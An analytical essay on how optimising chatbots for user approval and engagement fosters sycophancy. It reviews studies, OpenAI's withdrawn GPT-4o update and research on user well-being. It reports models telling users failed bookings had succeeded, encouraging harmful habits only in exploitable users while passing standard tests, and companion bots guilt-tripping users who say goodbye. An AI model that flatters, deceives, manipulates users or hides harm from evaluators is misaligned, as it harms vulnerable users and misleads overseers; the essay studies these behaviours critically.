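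Flattery also becomes more common well before the flattering answer gets the higher reward. At a weight of 0.2, the candid answer still scores higher, but the chance of the flattering one has risen from 2% to 17%. A team that checked only which answer scored higher would miss this change.

OpenAI's explanation of its GPT-4o update fits this arithmetic. It had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it concluded that this and other changes had together diluted the main reward signal, which had kept the model from flattering users too much. Each change had looked beneficial alone. This can easily happen when rewards are added together. If quality keeps a weight of 1 and the company adds approval at 0.3, the flattering answer gains 0.12, which doesn't close the gap of 0.2. A second change that favors the flattering answer by 0.1 wouldn't close it alone either, but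 the two changes together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02.

### Whether people like answers that serve them badly

The example assumes that people approve of the worse answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026). They first measured how often chatbots take the user's side, giving 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. For each model, they calculated the share of replies with a clear position that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

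The prompts came in three sets. The first was 3,027 general requests for advice, and people had endorsed the asker's action in 39% of their answers to these. The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. The strangers had found every one of these posters in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The third was 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of these actions.

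Cheng and colleagues' headline figure is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, because they selected Reddit posts in a way that made the human rate zero, and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero.

They then tested the effects of such replies in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the strangers who had condemned it. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a flattering or an unflattering chatbot for eight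 turns.

| Study | Participants | What they did | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 804 | Read a reply, warm or machine-like | +62% | −28% |
| 2b | 801 | Read a reply with a human or AI label | +43% | −21% |
| 3 | 800 | Chatted about a real conflict | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare the flattering condition with the unflattering one. The effect is smallest in the study closest to real use, though still clear. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read an unflattering reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

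Participants rated the flattering version's replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and trusted it more. In studies 2a and 3, their stated likelihood of returning to it with similar questions was also about 13% higher. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so nobody chose between them. Users who click a thumbs button also rate one answer without seeing what else the model could have said.

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the researcher Ben Tappin objects to reading these results as proof that flattering chatbots harm people. The experiments compare a flattering chatbot with an unflattering one, not with what the person would have done otherwise, which might well have been to complain to a spouse or a friend. In one experiment, the researchers instructed the unflattering chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which few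 friends would do. The human benchmark for the 49% figure came from strangers on Reddit and advice columnists, and people who know the user might be at least as flattering as the chatbots. Tappin still thinks the study is well designed for its narrower purpose of comparing more and less sycophantic AI.

The paper partly addresses Tappin's point. Cheng and colleagues repeated the Reddit comparison using judgments from paid online workers and got similar results, but those workers were strangers too. They also acknowledged that their experiments had no neutral condition, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. Tappin's point seems strongest to me against study 3, in which participants only had to recall a conflict similar to one of four examples. Some of them may have been in the right, and a chatbot that told them otherwise could have made them too apologetic.

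But the objection is much weaker when applied to the use of approval in training. A reward signal compares two answers that the same chatbot could give, regardless of what a spouse would have said, and the experiments make that comparison. They don't show how much of the penalty comes from disagreement and how much from harshness. A tactful answer that disagreed with the user might have lost fewer points than outright condemnation did.

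### How Claude's users rated risky conversations

Most everyday conversations with AI carry no obvious risk. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could undermine a user's judgment, which they call "disempowerment potential". The user might come away with a distorted picture of reality, let Claude make moral judgments for them, or let it take actions that should express their own values, such as writing a breakup message.

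To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed those with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each risk. On a test set, more than 95% of Opus's grades fell within one level of a human's. That is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale, so the exact rates deserve some caution. Sharma and colleagues also say that the method doesn't give high-precision estimates.

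According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 a severe risk of delegated moral judgment, and 1 in 6,000 a severe risk of delegated action. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

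These rates measure risk rather than actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they found signs that a user had done something they regretted or that didn't reflect their values. Both figures are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets sending a message may never return to tell Claude.

Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share of rated conversations with such a risk also grew over the period, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because Claude, its users or the mix of people leaving ratings had changed.

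Approval fell below average when the conversation showed that a user had followed Claude's moral verdict or sent a message it had written, and that this had gone badly. Some users wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition." Approval stayed above average when a user had adopted a false belief, presumably because the user still believed it.

People who click the rating buttons are not typical users, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so a tendency to rate personal conversations generously and failed coding sessions harshly can't fully explain it. They also used the kind of data that a company would use for an approval signal, while the participants in Cheng's experiments were answering a researcher's questions.

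### Training on engagement and on feedback

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, had already tried selecting replies for engagement in 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The researchers labeled a reply in past conversations as engaging if the user sent at least *K* more messages after it. In the simplest version *K* was 1, so any response from the user counted. They trained a reward model to predict the label. The chatbot drafted several replies to each new message, four in the early tests, and the app showed the user the one with the highest predicted score.

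The reward model only picked among drafts, and the chatbot itself stayed the same. Even so, A/B tests showed conversations up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30% in groups of at least 10,000 new users followed for 30 days. The gains grew as the researchers added data and had not leveled off at 24 million examples. Irvine and colleagues regarded engagement as the whole point of a social chatbot, so they gave it all the weight in the weighted sum. Higher retention is some evidence that people enjoyed the result, but the tests used a small model by today's standards and do not show whether the same would happen with a general assistant.

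A year later, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did change the model itself. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other AI models. After each round, they trained it on the conversations that got the most positive and most negative feedback.

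Some simulated users wanted support for a harmful habit and approved when they got it. Others asked for a flight booking that, unknown to them, always failed with an error. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence with the first group and telling the second group that their bookings had succeeded. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, changed in similar ways.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to give feedback that rewarded bad behavior, so the basic result is less surprising than it sounds. In their more important experiment, only 2% of the therapy users were easy to exploit. The model learned to recognize those users from background details in the prompt and encouraged their harmful behavior, while it gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.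 An average over all users would hide this kind of harm, and so would an A/B test, because 98% of users would be getting a good product.

Evidence from real users has since replaced some of the simulated evidence. OpenAI included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the reward for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. Sharma and colleagues then showed that real people give high ratings to conversations that risk distorting their beliefs. Neither case shows a model singling out vulnerable users, so the evidence for that behavior still comes from the simulation.

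### OpenAI's plans to use more user signals

In December 2025, seven months after OpenAI blamed user feedback for part of its sycophancy problem, Altman reportedly asked for such feedback to be used more. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed through its own source that he sent employees a memo on December 1 calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. Work on other projects, including advertising, would wait.

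In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) described OpenAI's chief executive as putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of more distant goals. In a passage that the blogger Jonathan Low (2025) reproduced, Altman tells employees to improve the product through "better use of user signals". The reporters took this to mean relying more on one-click feedback in training and less on professional evaluations of the chatbot's answers.

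Two news organizations therefore support the memo's existence, but the instruction about user signals rests on the Journal's account. "Better use" could mean giving clicks more weight or filtering out the clicks that reward flattery. The reporting shows what Altman asked for, but not how OpenAI then trained its models.

The same article describes how OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on user preferences. ziyunli's blog post named after the article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes people involved in the training. They said the model owed much of its popularity to head-to-head comparisons, in which ChatGPT shows a user two responses and records which one they prefer. ChatGPT ran millions of these a day, and staff called the approach LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Users liked the model more, but early versions trained heavily on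 these signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. The model may have become clearer or more pleasant to read, which is a real benefit, but preference votes don't show whether users chose a response for its charm or its usefulness.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian* relays a further report, from The Information, that engagement metrics were taking precedence in the later stages of OpenAI's training. The Decoder cites ChatGPT's tendency to end replies with several follow-up suggestions as a visible sign of this. That tendency is weak evidence on its own. Follow-up suggestions would fit an engagement target, but they can also be useful, and a company can produce them by giving the model a written instruction, without changing its training.

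### Countermeasures and their measured effects

The simplest remedy is to give approval less weight or remove it. The table above suggests this would work, but it would discard useful information, since a thumbs-down often means the answer was wrong. Most remedies that researchers have tested are meant to keep the signal and limit the damage.

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but the model still encouraged harmful behavior in the therapy conversations. Its scores on the public tests improved, which is arguably worse than no effect, because a company that relied on those tests would think it had solved the problem.

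The researchers had more success with a filter. A second AI model read each conversation before training and removed those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, even if the user had liked them. This reduced bad behavior in several settings, although no version of the filter worked best in all of them. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying about reservations, but the model learned to talk people out of traveling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter removed the behavior it could detect, but training still rewarded the model for not admitting failure.

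Another approach is to replace raw clicks with a preference model that has learned broader standards. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose from increasingly large sets of those answers. The share of chosen answers that took over the user's judgment changed little as the sets grew. The broader standards therefore seem to have removed most of the incentive that raw approval would create for such answers, but not to have discouraged them.

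Training directly against flattery has produced the largest reported improvement, a 70 to 85% drop in sycophancy scores that Anthropic measured in its late-2025 models. But Anthropic also says that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient, because many users in the December 2025 sample had asked Claude for a verdict or a script and it had complied. OpenAI's fixes after the GPT-4o update are harder to assess. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted at the end of July that the company had published only high-level summaries of them and had not arranged independent verification.

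Changes to presentation look less promising. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, neither a machine-like tone nor a label saying that an AI had written the reply weakened the effect of flattery on people's judgment, although participants trusted the labelled replies less.

The Claude ratings suggest that asking people later could be a different remedy. Suppose that a week after the email to the sister, the user's approval has risen from 0.5 to 0.8 for the candid answer and dropped from 0.9 to 0.4 for the flattering one. At a weight of 0.4, the rewards become 0.80 for the candid answer and 0.52 for the flattering one, so the approval term now favors the candid answer. Delayed ratings would be slower and scarcer than clicks, and people who had stopped using the product might not reply. They would also fail in some of the most serious cases. Users who had come to believe in a conspiracy against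 them still approved of the conversation after acting on that belief, so in those cases a company would need someone other than the user to judge whether the answer had helped.

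## What studies of chatbot users have found

Researchers can judge a chatbot by how lonely its users are, how much time they spend with other people, or whether they have come to believe plainly false things, rather than by whether they liked its answers. Most findings of harm come from studies of this kind, but some of these studies support changing a product much more strongly than others.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

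OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab collaborated on one of the first large studies, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). It began with people who already used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode to talk to the model aloud. A pop-up survey in November 2024 drew 4,076 responses, including 1,743 from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice on at least one day. The rest came from a random sample of voice users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

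The researchers also ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. Among about 6,000 power users, most rarely or never showed most of these signs. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people did so in over half of their conversations. But the classifiers can't show whether ChatGPT made these people more attached or they were already lonely when they started using it.

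The second study was a 28-day trial, which 981 people completed. The researchers asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three kinds of chatbot (text, a reserved voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of daily task (a personal topic, a practical one or no set topic). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", which covers compulsive or unhealthy habits.

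*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the trial's full report, states in its revised abstract that neither the kind of chatbot nor the kind of task had a significant effect. The earlier summary by Phang and colleagues reported that the voice versions did better than text among people who had used the chatbot for equally long. But a more engaging voice may lead people to talk for longer, so comparing only people with equal use partly undoes the randomization.

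Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond five minutes a day, rather than being randomly assigned an amount. Those who used it more ended up lonelier and socialized less, and the heaviest tenth of users also became more emotionally dependent on it. Some of this probably reflects who chose to use it heavily, since people who socialized less at the start went on to use it slightly more. The link between use and a later decline in socializing was stronger, with a correlation of about −0.22, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people had socialized at the start. That adjustment can't account for events during the study, such as a breakup in the second week, that could lead someone both to withdraw from friends and to use ChatGPT more.

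The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants finished the month less lonely but socializing less, and there is no way to tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. Only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, so the results exclude anyone who disliked the effect and quit.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants temporarily. They recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned 306 to avoid AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to avoid them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for messages sent from participants' ChatGPT accounts on other devices. Few participants had been looking for company. About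 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about 0.10 standard deviations. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also reported more in-person interaction (by 0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (by 0.10). Mood, broader psychological well-being and time spent working did not change significantly. Two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the gap in loneliness remained, at 0.16 standard deviations.

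Some participants said they had asked family members for recipes or colleagues for ideas. About 8% of the written comments described turning to people for help the commenters would otherwise have sought from an AI, while 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. Zhao and colleagues suggest that chatbots remove small occasions for contact, even when people use them only for practical reasons.

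Because participants were assigned to groups at random, this is much better evidence of cause than the heavy-user results from the OpenAI trial, but it is still fairly fragile. The researchers had planned the study to detect an effect three times as large, and small studies that detect small effects tend to overestimate them. The main result (*p* = 0.028) would narrowly miss the usual threshold after a strict correction for even two tests. About 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the one-day group, who stood to earn a bonus of $5.71 instead of $80. If the one-day group lost mostly people whose lives were going well, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of stopping. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for uneven dropout and got similar estimates. But participants knew what they had given up, and some may have made a special effort to see people.

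The finding matters for how companies interpret retention, because retention seems to reflect usefulness best among these users, who come back because the tool works. Someone who gets a good answer from ChatGPT has no reason to notice that they skipped a conversation with a colleague, and usage logs don't record that either. The effect was no larger among people who used AI for more minutes a day, although it was larger among those who had held an account for longer. A company that looked for harm only among its heaviest users, as the OpenAI and MIT results might suggest doing, could miss an effect like this.

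### Users of companion apps

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult Character.AI users in the United States for *The Rise of AI Companions*. More intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall. But people who gave companionship as their main reason for using the app had lower well-being, and the gap was wider among those who used it intensively or confided in it a lot. A company that tracked only intensity of use would miss this second pattern. Asking users why they came would help only partly, since 12% chose companionship as their main reason but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner".

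A single survey can't show which came first, and people with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from the app. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, therefore surveyed Character.AI users twice, about 12 months apart. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered the second. People who were heavily engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The estimated effect of engagement on well-being through in-person time is tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations. All three measurements came from the second survey, so a person may have become depressed first, then stopped seeing friends and turned to the app. The deactivation experiment makes the researchers' explanation somewhat more plausible because stopping increased in-person contact,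 though the participants used AI mostly for work and information.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or pressure to delay the user's exit, for example "You're leaving already?" The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, but it also sold no premium extras at the time, so this one example can't show that its legal form made the difference.

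The researchers then tested whether manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Curiosity and anger accounted for much of the extra engagement across the manipulative replies, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after such a reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

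This experiment is good evidence of cause, although it covers only a few minutes of a paid study and measures engagement, not harm. In an A/B test on session length, "one more thing" would come out as the best reply. Measuring retention might reveal the problem with cruder tactics, because a further experiment found that manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to quit the app, especially when the wording was needy or coercive. It would be less likely to reveal a problem with the curiosity line, which drew a negative reaction from only 4% of the people who kept talking after it.

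### Logs from people who reported harm

The most severe cases are so rare that a trial of a thousand people may not include any. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that they had suffered psychological harm. Many came through a support group, and journalists referred others. The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, and used a Gemini model to apply the codes to every message. On a sample of 560 judgments, the model matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

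Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Two researchers checked every message flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts and confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. The researchers also confirmed 82 messages about violence toward others. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, 33% and 17%.

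Conversations lasted more than twice as long as they otherwise did after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and users who are already absorbed may both invite such messages and keep talking. But they suggest that a chatbot trained to prolong conversations could learn to produce the messages that Moore and colleagues found in these cases.

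The study can't show how common such cases are, because the researchers chose people who had reported harm and left out logs with no sign of delusion. They also had no logs from unharmed users for comparison, so some of the behavior they counted may be just as frequent in conversations that end well. These limits matter much less for the worst replies, because a company can decide that its chatbot should stop encouraging self-harm without knowing how often it does so.

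### OpenAI's estimates of distress among users

OpenAI is in a much better position to say how common these conversations are, and it published estimates in October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* applied these percentages to the 800 million weekly users Altman claimed that month, which gives about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

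To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and searched ChatGPT's traffic for matches. It warned that detecting something so rare means accepting some false alarms. Invented numbers for a million users show how much this matters:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who really show signs | 500 | 1,200 |
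| Share of them that the system detects | 80% | 50% |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 600 |
| Flagged by mistake | 300 | 100 |
| Total flagged | 700 (0.07%) | 700 (0.07%) |

The system flags 0.07% of users in both cases, but the true rate in case B is more than twice that in case A. OpenAI's post doesn't give the system's error rates, so a reader can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT had caused or worsened anyone's condition. Any group of 800 million people includes many with psychosis or thoughts of suicide, and some of them will write to a chatbot about it. The figures also cover only a single week, so the number of people affected over a year is probably larger. Later figures may not show a trend, because OpenAI said it would keep changing its definitions and tools and that future measurements might not be comparable.

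OpenAI made firmer claims about its model than about its users. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80% across these areas. Clinicians found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. Even the clinicians often differed about what a good answer was, agreeing with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

### Tests of how models behave

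OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests it runs on future models. The updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI built these tests from cases that its models were handling badly, so the scores don't represent ordinary use.

Outside researchers have written similar tests. For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted psychologists and online-safety practitioners to draw up a code for chatbots. Under the code, a chatbot should be open about not being human and should not manufacture intimacy or prolong a conversation beyond what the user came for. The researchers then collected 969 opening messages, a third written by real ChatGPT users and the rest adapted from such messages. They ran 3,147 checks on the replies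 of each of 26 models, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge.

Grok-3 had the highest violation rate, at 67.3%, and Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, had the lowest, at 13.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 broke the code in 28.6% of checks, although it scores higher than Grok-4.7 on general benchmarks. Giving models more time to reason did not help. These results suggest that the failures depend on what a company trains for and will not disappear as models become more capable.

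Huang and colleagues chose messages that had provoked violations in older models, so these rates are also higher than users would normally see. Some of the rules are debatable, such as the one against a chatbot using "we" in a way that implies it is human. More importantly, the test measures replies rather than their effects on readers, so a model could improve its score without making anyone less lonely. However, a company can run the test on every version before people use it, while a study of loneliness takes weeks and requires people to have used the product.

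### Trials that found relief or no effect

Chatbots also help some people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial of adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, in which those who used an AI chatbot improved significantly more than those on a waiting list. De Freitas and colleagues, who documented the manipulative farewells, found in earlier work that talking to an AI companion can ease loneliness.

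Other trials found little or no effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on their social health. In a two-week trial by Li, Folk and colleagues (abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*), 296 first-semester university students exchanged daily messages with a supportive chatbot or another student, or wrote a short journal entry. Metko reported in a summary of the trial that only students with a human partner became less lonely. The partners had met in person at the start, which may explain some of the difference.

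Two larger studies suggest harm. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, in which chatting with a bot felt good but may have left people lonelier. Folk and Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year and linked increased chatbot use to greater loneliness, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Their study was exploratory and tracked people's own habits, so, like the Character.AI surveys, it can't establish whether chatbot use caused the loneliness.

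These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies compared chatbots with different things. A chatbot could easily help people more than a place on a waiting list, no more than a word game, and less than a new friend. People could also feel relief at the end of a conversation but be lonelier a month later. And a trial that prescribes ten minutes a day provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

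### What the evidence would justify

The farewell experiment supports the most direct action. It isolates a behavior that keeps people in a conversation without their enjoying it more. Users would lose very little without that behavior, so a company could reasonably remove it at once, without waiting for proof of lasting harm. The chat logs justify equally quick action on the worst replies, because a serious failure should be fixed before it happens again. But the logs don't establish how many users are at risk.

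The deactivation experiment measured a causal effect, but participants gave up every AI assistant at once, so it doesn't show which feature to change. It gives a company good reason to measure loneliness in its own holdout groups and to stop treating a return visit as proof of benefit. It wouldn't justify discouraging everyone from using chatbots, because the average effect was small and the tools are useful. The surveys of heavy users and of companionship are even weaker evidence. They support easy, reversible steps, such as the break reminders OpenAI has added to long sessions, and they help identify what to test next.

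OpenAI's prevalence figures justify spending heavily on how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, though they don't justify blaming it for that distress. Even if a model handles only one in a hundred such conversations badly, that affects thousands of people a week. A company that accepts the code behind a test like EUDAIMONIA could use the results to justify holding back a new version that does much worse than the current one.

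The evidence on chatbots and well-being is mixed. Well-designed trials have found relief, no effect and harm, and the average effects are small. But calling the evidence mixed is convenient for a company because it treats separate questions as one. The evidence is mixed on whether chatbots make people lonelier, but not on whether a chatbot should plead with someone who is trying to leave. The description also makes the uncertainty sound unavoidable, when a large company could reduce much of it.

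By a standard formula, an experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a change in loneliness of 0.02 standard deviations, a fifth of the change Zhao and colleagues found. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.077% in the share of users flagged for signs of psychosis or mania, it would need about 2.4 million in each group. No university could recruit that many people, and outside researchers generally lack access to the companies' own data. The two groups together would be about half a percent of ChatGPT's weekly users.

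In such an experiment, false alarms would make the groups harder to compare. Phang and colleagues also argue that people should be able to opt in to experiments on their emotional well-being, and a sample of volunteers would be smaller and less typical. But OpenAI already gives new versions to some users before others and compares how much each group uses the chatbot. It could also count the flagged conversations in each group, without exposing anyone to a version it wasn't already planning to test.

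## How a launch is decided when metrics and warnings disagree

In April 2025, OpenAI tried several new versions of GPT-4o on ChatGPT users. It released the version with the best usage data, even though its testers disliked it, then withdrew it within days and published an unusually frank account of the mistake. Later that year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reconstructed the decision from interviews with employees.

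### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In the year after releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into a single model. The April changes included better use of memory, fresher data and the new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

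The company already had some reason to worry. In March, Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it could not tell whether the emails came from a few unusual users or whether many others were having similar experiences and had not written in.

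According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. These were offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts without users. OpenAI reported that the offline results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions specifically measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

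This gap was surprising because OpenAI had already told its models in writing not to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the Model Spec had an entire section on the subject, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so building one was feasible.

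OpenAI then ran an A/B test of the remaining candidates, and a version that staff called HH performed best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's account doesn't include the size of the advantage. Choosing a version this way favors the one that brings people back most, whether it is useful or flattering.

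The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

OpenAI released HH anyway, starting on Thursday, April 24, and reaching all users on Friday. Complaints began right away. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about a day. Adler doubted that instructions alone could solve the problem, because a model told not to flatter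 people might learn to avoid only the flattery they would notice.

The rollback returned hundreds of millions of daily users to a version from late March called GG. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had by then written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG as well as the update being rolled back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. The reason this time was capability rather than growth, although a more capable model also helps a company compete for users.

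Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. Their article does not match each case to a version of the model, so it can't show how many would have happened without GG.

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the New York Times agree that good user data outweighed the testers' unease, but they differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. The employees said the team had identified the problem and was discussing it in a dedicated channel.

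Both versions could be literally true if the Slack discussion never entered the formal test results. OpenAI also acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. If testers had only a vague feeling, OpenAI needed better ways to turn it into evidence, but if they had a correct diagnosis, the company needed to give them more authority. Its May promise to weigh "qualitative signals" doesn't give testers that authority.

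The accounts also describe the user data differently. OpenAI said that people who tried the model seemed to like it, while the employees said that people came back to it more often. The two descriptions don't contradict each other, since OpenAI says it checks usage patterns in any A/B test, but its explanation of this decision doesn't mention return rates.

The largest difference is over the rollback. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior". That was probably accurate in comparison with HH, but the statement did not mention that the restored version was also too sycophantic.

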